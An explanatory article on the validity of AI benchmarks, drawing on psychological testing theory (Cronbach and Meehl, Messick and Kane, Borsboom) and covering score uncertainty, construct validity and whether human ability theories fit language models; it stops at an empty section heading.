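# Validity of AI benchmarks: content, concurrent and criterion validity from psychological testing

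## What a benchmark is and the four kinds of test validity

A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and scientists cite them as evidence that a model can reason or do mathematics. Such claims assume that the score measures something beyond success on those particular items. Psychologists face the same problem with tests of intelligence or anxiety. They use the term validity to mean, roughly, how well the evidence supports an interpretation of a score. Most of the terms that AI researchers now borrow go back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), in which the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out four kinds of validity, each of which calls for a different kind of study.

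### The parts of a benchmark

Modern benchmarks began as a way for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to judge the AI projects it funded. Earlier projects had promised translation or object recognition within a few years and fallen far short, and the agency's staff had trouble judging whether anyone had made progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how, in the late 1980s, the agency began to pose a concrete problem, release data for building systems, and score every system on data that the builders had not seen.

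MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, has this form. Each item is a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, the model has to name the digit, and a public leaderboard ranks models by the share they get right. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved. Benchmarks for language models work the same way, except that they usually don't include training data, because developers have already trained the models on a vast collection of text.

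Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, uses sequence continuation, a common task in intelligence tests, as an example that shows the parts of a benchmark. (A nomological network is the system of laws and expected correlations that gives a word such as "reasoning" its scientific meaning.) The task is to predict a symbol from the symbols before it. The task formalisation turns this description into concrete problems by specifying which sequences to include and which answers to allow. Each problem, such as "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?", is called an item. An error definition then converts each answer into a number. In this example, 21 continues the Fibonacci sequence and gets an error of 0, while any other answer gets 1. The score is the average error over all items, and the ranking sorts the models by score. Leaderboards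 often show accuracy instead, so an average error of 0.2 appears as 80%.

Nearly all of this has a counterpart in psychology. The model is the test-taker, the error definition is the scoring key, and the average is the test score. The ranking serves the same purpose as the norms of an intelligence test, which compare one person's result with other people's. The ranking is important because a model's score rarely has any meaning on its own, as Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic observes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

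Psychological testing is an imperfect match for AI benchmarking. A researcher can run the same model on as many further items as the budget allows, while psychologists can seldom bring the same people back for dozens of tests. But a language model may well have seen the answers before it is tested, which is normally not true of a person taking an intelligence test.

### From a score to an expected error

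The score describes the items in the benchmark. Almost everyone who quotes it wants to know how the model would do on other items of the same sort, and statistics supplies the bridge. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for an item, $y_i$ for its correct answer, $\ell$ for the error definition and $n$ for the number of items. The empirical error is the average over the items at hand:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

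The expected error is the average over the whole distribution of items from which these $n$ came, or in other words the result that an endless supply of fresh items would produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify reading the empirical error as an estimate of the expected error.

- **Independence.** The items must be independent of the models. A developer who trains on them breaks this condition, and researchers call the result contamination.
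- **One distribution.** The items must be independent draws from a single distribution.
- **Enough items.** The sample must be large enough for the average to settle near its long-run value.

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Researchers can sometimes reuse a test set for years, adjusting their methods to earlier results, without invalidating the inference, but the guaranteed margin of error can widen considerably. In weather forecasting, draws are not independent because one day's weather resembles the next, so the benchmark WeatherBench separates training data from test data by date and uses a new year's weather for each evaluation. Nobody can directly check that items come from one distribution. In practice, the condition guides data collection and limits the population to which the estimate applies.

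"Enough" has a more exact answer. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 items right, an accuracy of 80%. When every item counts as 0 or 1, the standard error of the accuracy $p$, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the long-run one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Because the error shrinks with the square root of $n$, halving it takes 2,000 items.

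That figure is too small when items come in groups. Suppose the 500 items are five questions on each of 100 passages, and a model that understands a passage gets all five right and otherwise gets all five wrong. The 500 answers then carry no more information than 100 would, and the standard error is 4 points. Real cases fall between this extreme and fully independent items. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller calculated its standard error for Anthropic models as 0.44 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 points when he allowed for it.

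Noise in a benchmark score comes partly from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and partly from the choice of questions. Asking the same questions again reduces only the model's share. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

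Comparing two models requires a separate calculation. If a second model scores 83% on the same 500 items, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points when the two scores are treated as unrelated. But models tend to get the same items wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, Miller's formula for paired comparisons reduces the standard error to about 1.7 points, and the gap is still smaller than the 3.4 points needed for significance at the 95% level. Such gaps are common on leaderboards. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these tests, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

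First place can be just as unstable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict life outcomes at age 15 for a group of American children. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when the organisers redrew the test set at random, the winning model for school grades changed in more than half of the draws.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the items test. If the 500 sequence problems were replaced with 500 spelling questions and the model got 400 of them right, the standard error would again be 1.8 points. The same holds if the items test something other than their label. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a mathematics test on which many students go wrong because they misread the question. A low score on that test means something different from a low score caused by weak mathematics, however many items the test has. Miller writes that treating the questions as draws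 from a larger population allows the analyst to study the underlying skill. Strictly, the analyst can draw conclusions only about performance on the population of similar questions. Validation is needed to establish whether success on those questions amounts to the skill.

### The four kinds of validity in 1955

Psychologists first defined validity as the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, but this definition proved hard to use. *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* (2018), a textbook by the psychometrician Deborah Bandalos, illustrates the problem with an invented test of extroversion whose developers define an extrovert as someone who speaks in a loud voice. The test measures what its developers say it does, but it would still be a poor way for an employer to choose salespeople.

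J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". This definition requires a trustworthy measure to correlate with, and most psychological attributes had none. Even where an outcome was available, it could be the wrong one. John Jenkins, who had helped the US Navy select combat pilots during the Second World War, warned that investigators tend to accept whatever is convenient to measure. Flying skill was easy to score objectively, but judgment and emotional adjustment, which arguably mattered as much, were harder.

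Between 1950 and 1954, an American Psychological Association committee chaired by Cronbach, with Meehl as a member, worked out what a publisher should investigate before publishing a test. Its report distinguished predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper explains all four and defends construct validity, the committee's main innovation.

**Predictive validity** is how well a test score predicts a criterion, which is an independent measure of the outcome the test user cares about. The investigator gives the test, waits, measures the criterion on the same people and computes the correlation between the two. The test itself may be of no interest. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

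To test **concurrent validity**, an investigator uses the same design as for predictive validity but obtains both measures at about the same time. The investigator may want to compare test scores with a current fact about the person, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, or to justify replacing one test with a cheaper one. For example, a school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test needs to know that pupils who do well on one also do well on the other. Cronbach and Meehl group predictive and concurrent validity together as "criterion-oriented" validation.

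To establish **content validity**, the investigator defines a universe of items and samples systematically from it, so the argument is mostly deductive and requires no outside measure. This suits cases in which the behaviour on the test is the behaviour of interest. In a school examination, for example, the examiner wants to know whether pupils have learned what the teacher taught, and correlating their results with another test would be an indirect way to find out.

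**Construct validity** is relevant when an investigator interprets a test score as a measure of an attribute that no set procedure defines, which Cronbach and Meehl call a construct. Their example is an unnamed test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show how well X predicts sweating. But if an investigator claims that it proves X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that X might equally measure academic ambition, and the investigator then needs other kinds of evidence. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation.

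They say an investigator must take on this larger job when neither an outside criterion nor a stock of items to sample from is accepted as a fully adequate definition of the quality being tested. Whether this applies depends on what the test's users will accept. For example, a firm that wants a model to sort its incoming invoices into twelve categories can sample from last year's invoices and treat the result as a work sample. A claim that a model reasons well requires the larger job, because there is no agreed stock of all reasoning problems to sample from and no single outcome that everyone would accept as the mark of good reasoning.

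Psychologists later merged predictive and concurrent validity into "criterion-related" validity, and many came to see all the evidence as bearing on one overall judgment about what a score means. The motive was partly practical: Anne Anastasi complained in 1986 that researchers were ticking off the types of validity like a checklist, whatever the test's purpose. The committee's 1954 report was the first of six such documents, according to the website of its successor, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (*history of the standards*). The latest edition, from 2014, applies validity to how scores are interpreted and used, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The older names survive as labels for kinds of evidence, and AI researchers mostly use them that way.

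### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Several of these studies come down to asking whether two measures put the same models in the same order. The usual statistic is the Spearman correlation, written $\rho$, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Take five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. With $n$ models and no ties,

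$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

Even a value of 0.8 is weak evidence with so few models. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 8 of those agree with the first ranking at least this well. Two unrelated benchmarks would therefore reach 0.8 or higher about once in 15 tries. The statistic also depends only on the models' order, not on the size of their scores. If every model scored 30 points lower on the second benchmark, $\rho$ would still be 1.

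Rankings can therefore be stable even when the scores behind them are imprecise. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark that generates its items from 100 templates, each filled in 20 different ways. Ranking the models on a random 10 of the templates gave an order that had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the order from all 100. Some of this agreement arises because the 10 templates are among the 100. The accuracy of one model in one language still had a standard error of 2.29 points with all 100 templates, and halving that error would take about 400. The correlation of 0.96 is consistent with the uncertain order of neighbouring models that *evalci* reports. Swapping two adjacent models barely changes the rank correlation when many models are ranked, so it can be close to 1 even when the order of any two closely matched models is little better than a guess.

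### The four kinds applied to benchmarks

The vocabulary of validity reached machine learning largely through research on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019; published in conference proceedings in 2021), Jacobs and Wallach argued that many harmful systems rest on a mismatch between a construct and the quantity used to measure it. One of their examples is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software measured need by the cost of a patient's past care. Black patients had less access to care and so had lower costs at the same level of need, and in one such model only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

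Jacobs and Wallach combined several traditions into seven aspects of construct validity: face, content, convergent, discriminant, predictive, hypothesis and consequential. Wallach and other colleagues later applied these terms to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applied them to language models that grade other models' output.

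The table sets the committee's four kinds beside their counterparts for benchmarks, mostly in the sense that Freiesleben gives them.

| Kind | Meaning in 1955 | Meaning for a benchmark | Other labels in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The items sample a defined universe | The items represent the task, and the builder can justify the task formalisation and the error definition | Internal validity or generalisation (for the sampling); conceptualisation (for the link to the task) |
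| Concurrent | The test agrees with a criterion, or with the test it would replace, at about the same time | Two independently built benchmarks of the same task agree | Convergent validity, external validity, extrapolation |
| Predictive | The test correlates with a criterion that the investigator measures later | Scores go with success in the real-world use that they stand in for | Criterion validity |
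| Construct | A body of evidence supports reading the score as a measure of an attribute | Scores for an ability such as reasoning relate to scores for other abilities as theory predicts | Proxy validity |

The meaning of content validity has broadened since Cronbach and Meehl, for whom it meant sampling from a universe that the test's users already accept. Freiesleben includes the three statistical conditions and also requires theoretical reasons for the task formalisation, the items and the error definition. He attributes all of this to Cronbach and Meehl, but their account of content validity does not mention error definitions. They discuss faulty scoring, in tests of "empathy", under construct validity.

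The extension is still useful because careful sampling cannot settle some of the decisions in building a benchmark. The builder of a sequence benchmark, for example, has to decide whether "Monday, Wednesday, Friday" belongs in it alongside the Fibonacci numbers, and whether an answer that follows a different but defensible rule should count as wrong.

The meaning of concurrent validity changes more, because neither measure has to be more trusted than the other. In the spelling example, the school already trusts dictation and judges the new test against it. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024), a machine learning paper, keeps this sense and uses the term for how well a score predicts the result of an already validated measure. Freiesleben applies it to two benchmarks that are both meant to measure, say, sequence continuation, and neither need be the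 standard for judging the other. If they disagree, the study cannot show which is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about two tests of one construct, where the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct itself.

Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two measures can also create a false sense of security if nobody has properly validated the comparison measure. For example, two tools that predict reoffending will tend to agree if both count arrests as crimes.

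Other writers call agreement between benchmarks convergent validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath, because a model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, uses the term in its subtitle. Writers usually pair convergent validity with discriminant validity, the requirement that tests of different constructs correlate less.

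"External validity" is the more confusing label because it has two meanings. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses it for model rankings that hold up across datasets, according to Sühr, Dorner and colleagues in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025). But in Hardt's textbook with Benjamin Recht, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the external aspect of validity is whether a score predicts outside criteria, which is much closer to the block test. Freiesleben and Zezulka used the terms internal, external and content validity in an early version of their paper, then replaced them with generalisation, extrapolation and conceptualisation inferences in the published version.

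The label for the last row of the table also varies. According to *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Salaudeen and colleagues use "proxy validity" to mean whether a score represents a hidden ability such as reasoning. They distinguish it from criterion validity.

Timing once separated predictive from concurrent validity, but for real-world outcomes it largely no longer does. Jacobs and Wallach allow predictive validity to rest on facts that precede or even cause the measurement, provided the measure does not already include them. Freiesleben uses the single term criterion validity. In his example, a user who picks a language model to fill in tax forms because of its high reasoning score needs evidence that reasoning scores correlate strongly with skill at tax forms. If a researcher gathered the scores and the completed forms in the same week, the 1954 committee would have called the study concurrent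 validation.

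## Philosophical arguments about when a score measures an ability

Suppose a model scores 85% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and its developer concludes that the model reasons well. The score may be accurate and consistent with scores on other science tests, but whether it supports the conclusion depends on what it takes for a score to measure an ability. Cronbach and Meehl thought the score has to fit into a network of scientific laws. The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later asked for a sound argument from the score to the conclusion. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues hold that the ability must exist and cause the scores.

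### Why the other kinds of evidence run out

No sample of reasoning problems would satisfy every user of a test, because one user would include legal disputes and chess problems while another would allow only formal logic.

An investigator could use a criterion instead, such as experts' ratings of the model's arguments. But a criterion may be no more valid than the test. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing are compulsively rigid, and who checks the test against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. Checking the psychiatrist against some higher authority only raises the same question about that authority.

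Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that they measure the intended ability either. Sühr and colleagues point out that scores on benchmarks said to measure general intelligence might all reflect the amount of computation used to train each model.

Even a poor criterion can be a useful starting point. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists looked for something that had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back his schoolwork. Cronbach and Meehl compare the scale to the thermometer, which people could at first check only against the sense of touch. The thermometer replaced touch because its readings were more regular and because physicists eventually had a theory that explained them.

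### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl generalise from such cases in six principles, which in condensed form are:

1. To say scientifically what something is, one states the laws in which it occurs. The system of these laws is the nomological network.
2. The laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observables, or constructs with other constructs. They may be statistical.
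3. A construct is admissible only if some of the laws in its network involve observables.
4. Learning more about a construct means adding to its network or making parts of it more definite.
5. An addition is justified if it leads to predictions that observation confirms, or if it reduces the number of laws needed for the same predictions. When observations don't fit, scientists have some freedom in choosing what to change.
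6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of the air in a room, although they measure the two in different ways.

In their example of how a network is used, an investigator builds an intelligence test from vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge, similarities, reaction time, line bisection and sensitivity to touch. Scores on the first four correlate with each other and the other three correlate with nothing, so the investigator reinterprets intelligence as skill with words. Then a test with coloured blocks, which the examiner explains in mime, turns out to be closely related to the first four. This casts doubt on the verbal interpretation, and the investigator has to revise the concept again.

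On this account, a developer who says that a model reasons well also has to state a network of laws about reasoning. These might include the laws that models with higher reasoning scores also solve more unfamiliar planning problems, and that rewording a question barely changes their answers. The GPQA score by itself implies no such laws, so without the network no result could confirm or refute the developer's interpretation. Readers also have to accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't.

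They also think the answer should be a matter of degree, and they show how to put limits on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable differences in scores have nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then about 36% is a tentative lower limit on the share that reflects creativity. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%. A researcher could do the same for GPQA with a separate test of factual recall, provided the definition of reasoning excludes recall.

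### Validity as an argument

For Messick and Kane, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, and the question is whether evidence and assumptions support that interpretation. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this view to benchmarks. They write $M(F)$ for the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ for the assumptions and $I$ for the intended inference, and require that

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

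The measurement and the assumptions together must entail the conclusion. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must then doubt the measurement or a particular assumption, and researchers can investigate that doubt. The researcher first states the intended inference precisely, then works out which assumptions would make it follow from the measurement, collects evidence for and against each assumption, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

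Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the procedure to the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict life outcomes of American teenagers. Even the best models did badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the top scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. These scores would show that such events are inherently unpredictable only if the best models came close to the best possible prediction and the data left out nothing important. The variety of methods that the 160 teams used gives the first assumption some support, although the sample was small. The second assumption is false. Researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families, mostly in cases where the predicted grades had been wrong, and found that one child who did better than predicted had strong support from people outside the immediate family,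 which the survey had not recorded. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore draw the weaker conclusion that many life events can be predicted better than chance, but that accuracy is likely to stay low.

Researchers can directly observe most of the outcomes in that example, such as grades and layoffs. The claim "This model reasons well" is harder to assess this way because even the first step requires a precise definition of reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka acknowledge that their list of conditions is incomplete for such claims. They suggest also checking whether scores correlate with measures of related abilities and not with measures of unrelated ones.

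Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, organise the evidence around the claim being made. They first ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable or about a construct, and then whether it is about what the benchmark measured. For GPQA, the different claims require the following evidence.

| Claim based on GPQA accuracy | What the claim is about | Main evidence needed |
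|---|---|---|
| The model answers graduate-level multiple-choice science questions accurately | The thing measured | The questions cover the three sciences, and results hold up in the settings where the claim is meant to apply |
| The model answers scientific questions accurately in general | Something else that is directly measurable | The above, plus evidence that GPQA scores predict results on, for example, real graduate examinations |
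| The model has general reasoning ability | A construct | The above, plus evidence that the test captures the parts of reasoning, agrees with other reasoning tests and is separable from knowledge and memorisation |

Using only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, they find the case for the third claim incomplete. The questions may not cover the different parts of reasoning, and the paper does not compare GPQA with other explicit tests of reasoning. It is also unclear how much of the score comes from knowing the subject or remembering the answers.

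The main attraction of this approach is that the first claim can still be reasonable when the third fails. Salaudeen and colleagues say that if scores on olympiad mathematics reliably predict scores on textbook linear algebra, people can use the olympiad scores to make that prediction even while theorists argue about what "mathematical reasoning" means. But for claims about constructs, they too ask for a nomological network, and they say AI research does not yet have an explicit one.

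### Validity as causation

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Kitchen scales meet this definition because a heavier bag of flour compresses the spring further. Nobody needs to know how weight correlates with other properties of flour to see that the scales measure weight. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

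Borsboom and colleagues object to the network account because correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size" (quoted by Freiesleben). For example, suppose that the answers to a set of logic puzzles and a test of working memory have both leaked onto the web, and that larger models have memorised more of them. Scores on the two tests will then correlate, as a theory of reasoning predicts, even if neither test measures what it is supposed to measure. A defender of networks can answer that a richer network would reveal the problem, because it would also predict that the models do well on new puzzles. That is a fair answer, but the extra test works by finding out what produced the scores, which is what Borsboom and colleagues wanted to know.

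Under the causal account, GPQA scores show how well a model reasons only if the model has a reasoning ability and differences in that ability cause differences in the scores. Showing that a mental attribute exists can take decades even in humans. Sühr and colleagues, who adopt Borsboom's definition, give the example of working memory. Psychologists began to distinguish it from short-term memory in 1974, but only after many years of experiments did the evidence indicate that the two are connected but distinct. AI researchers have the advantage that they can change a model's parameters, training data or prompt and see whether the scores change as expected.

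Cronbach and Meehl also valued such interventions. They cite the psychologist Stanley Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on conventional verbal tests. Porteus argued from this that mazes measured planning better. Cronbach and Meehl saw such evidence as supporting one part of a network, whereas Borsboom and colleagues hold that the causal link makes a test valid.

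### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben compares the three accounts and concludes that the network suits current research on language models best. His objection to the causal account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He considers three replies:

- Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a model produce its behaviour, might locate the ability. So far, Freiesleben says, this research has mainly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge.
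- Researchers could stop attributing abilities to models until they have such evidence. Freiesleben thinks this too restrictive, because people find the vocabulary useful for describing and predicting what models do.
- Researchers could say that the ability simply is the behaviour. But how a model behaves on reasoning tasks does not cause how it behaves on tasks about other people's beliefs. Without causes, only a pattern of statistical relations remains, and that is close to a nomological network.

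The first two replies make the causal account more defensible than Freiesleben suggests. A supporter of Borsboom can agree that nobody has located reasoning inside a language model and conclude that nobody has yet shown that any benchmark measures it. That conclusion would be inconvenient for developers, but this is not evidence that the definition is wrong. Freiesleben's argument is stronger as practical advice, since researchers can test a network with existing methods.

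Freiesleben objects that the argument-based account says little about what a construct such as reasoning is. Messick also included the ethical consequences of using a test in validity, which Freiesleben thinks makes it hard to tell where validity is established. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network. Freiesleben still considers the argument-based account suitable for narrower targets such as weather forecasting, and he had used it a few months earlier in his paper with Zezulka. He and Salaudeen and colleagues therefore disagree less than their labels suggest. Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim and bring in a network when the claim is about a construct, whereas Freiesleben would have researchers draw up the network before they build the benchmark.

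His example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, or CHC, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account of human cognitive abilities. It has three levels. At the bottom are narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence. In the middle are broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. At the top is a general factor, *g*, which accounts for the tendency of people who are good at one capability to be good at others. Psychologists disagree about whether *g* is a real thing, but the network account needs only the pattern of correlations. Freiesleben's design process has four steps:

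1. Define the network. Reasoning consists of inductive tasks such as sequences, deductive tasks such as syllogisms, and planning tasks. The researcher also states how it relates to other capabilities. Freiesleben's example has a positive relationship with working memory and none with emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task and check its content, concurrent and criterion validity.
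3. Combine the task scores into a capability score, do the same for the other capabilities, and test whether the scores of all models on the leaderboard correlate as the network implies.
4. If they don't, revise the benchmarks or the network and repeat the process.

The capability score in the third step is a weighted average of the task scores $s_j$, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1:

$$S_{\text{reasoning}} = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

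The choice of weights can change how two models compare. Suppose one model scores 90 on sequences, 80 on syllogisms and 40 on planning, and another scores 40, 80 and 90. With equal weights, both get 70. If sequences count for half and the other two tasks for a quarter each, the first model gets 75 and the second 62.5.

Under this procedure, GPQA alone could not show that a model reasons well, because the claim would depend on a whole set of benchmarks and on how their scores relate to each other. Even if the procedure succeeded completely, it would show only that the benchmarks measure reasoning relative to the chosen network, and researchers with different networks would mean different things by "reasoning".

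Borsboom and colleagues doubted that psychologists could ever identify a term by its place in a network of relations. Freiesleben replies that these networks can be much richer for language models than in psychology, because a model can be given any number of tests. But estimating a correlation across models also requires many models that differ independently. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pre-trained ones. A network covering hundreds of tasks could therefore rest on few independent cases.

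### Whether a theory of human abilities fits language models

CHC describes people, and Sühr and colleagues doubt that tests and theories of this kind apply to machines. They compare giving a language model a human intelligence test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a score on a test calibrated on humans as a measurement of the same trait in a model, unless the test has been validated again for models.

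The relevant statistical condition is measurement invariance, meaning that a test works in the same way in different groups. In a simple model, the answer to item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the person's true level of the trait, $\alpha_i$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise and $\lambda_i$, the factor loading, reflects how strongly the trait affects the answer. Full invariance requires that two test-takers with the same $\xi$ have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If the loadings differ between people and language models, the same total can mean different things in the two groups.

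Sühr and colleagues checked this by giving a 2023 version of GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. They had to leave out another 18 of the 60 items because the model gave the same answer every time.

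This is a weak test of the wider objection. The human scores varied because individuals differ, whereas GPT-4's answers varied through random sampling within one model. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a single model as a population is disputable. The questionnaire also measures personality, so the result is little evidence about tests of reasoning. But it does illustrate why similar totals are poor evidence. If half the items are reverse-scored, a model that always picks 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 averages exactly 3, close to typical human averages, without having any personality.

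The same doubt applies to comparisons between models. MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so more training on legal questions can raise a model's overall average considerably. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that such training increases general intelligence. They accept benchmarks for ranking models but not as a measure of a trait on which all models can be compared.

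*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues against giving human intelligence tests to machines because developers can study the tasks, solve them in the abstract and write the solution into a program, as the developer of ANALOGY did in the 1960s. The paper recommends using the methods of psychological testing to design new tests for machines. These would focus on how well a system acquires new skills rather than on the knowledge and skills it already has.

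Freiesleben agrees that human abilities and a language model's may be organised differently, but he still wants to start from CHC. People who read that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would for a person, and a theory of human abilities keeps the technical meaning close to that ordinary meaning. Researchers can change the network later if the data require it.

Sühr and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that claims about traits with an obvious human counterpart, such as machine intelligence, have to make sense within the networks that psychologists established for humans. But if the human pattern does not fit, they would rather define new constructs, some of which might have no human equivalent, for the ways models actually differ. Freiesleben would let researchers revise the network and keep using the word "reasoning". Each revision weakens his reason for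 starting with CHC, because readers who take the word in its everyday sense will be a little more mistaken each time.

### When the theory and the data conflict

According to Freiesleben, some studies suggest that a language model can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory implies that the two go together. The benchmarks may be bad measures of one or both, or the theory may not hold for language models. Cronbach and Meehl add that any failed prediction may also be due to a badly designed study.

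This is a version of the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A prediction follows from several assumptions together, so when it fails, we can conclude only that one or more of them is false. Salaudeen and colleagues value an explicit network partly because it at least shows which assumptions might be false.

When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl advise using earlier evidence to decide whether to doubt the measure or the theory. The failure counts mainly against the new measure if the theory has survived many varied tests, and against the theory if the measure has the better record. Most cases in the psychology of their time lay in between, and Cronbach and Meehl describe the choice there as a gamble on where further work will be productive.

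Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for designing them are still immature. That is a good reason to check them, but the theory is also open to doubt. The large body of evidence behind CHC comes from people, and it does not establish that working memory and reasoning correlate in a language model. Borsboom and colleagues would add that even a perfect fit does not establish what causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so a fit with the network is at least necessary. But Cronbach and Meehl mention two tests of the same construct that hardly correlate, because a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other.

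Their main safeguard against endless adjustment is that an investigator who changes the network must test the new version on fresh data before publishing it, because the change amounts to redefining the construct. For a language-model benchmark, this could mean using new items and models that played no part in the revision. Otherwise a researcher could remove the link between reasoning and working memory because of one leaderboard's results, then cite the same results as proof that the benchmark measures reasoning.

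Cronbach and Meehl hold the users of a test to a stricter standard than its developers. A developer whose test disagrees with the theory may privately blame the theory, as long as the research continues with a better one. Users can't do this, because the burden of proof is on the test. Cronbach and Meehl write that until the predictions and the data agree, a score can at most suggest conclusions that other evidence must confirm.

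## Justifying the task and the choice of test items

Benchmark builders choose the items before any model has a score, so they cannot defend the choice with correlations. They must instead explain what the test is about and why these items represent it. According to *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025), a study of personality tests, the evidence for content validity consists mainly of experts' judgments about the items, whereas other kinds of validity often rely on statistics.

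### The task in words and the task as a dataset

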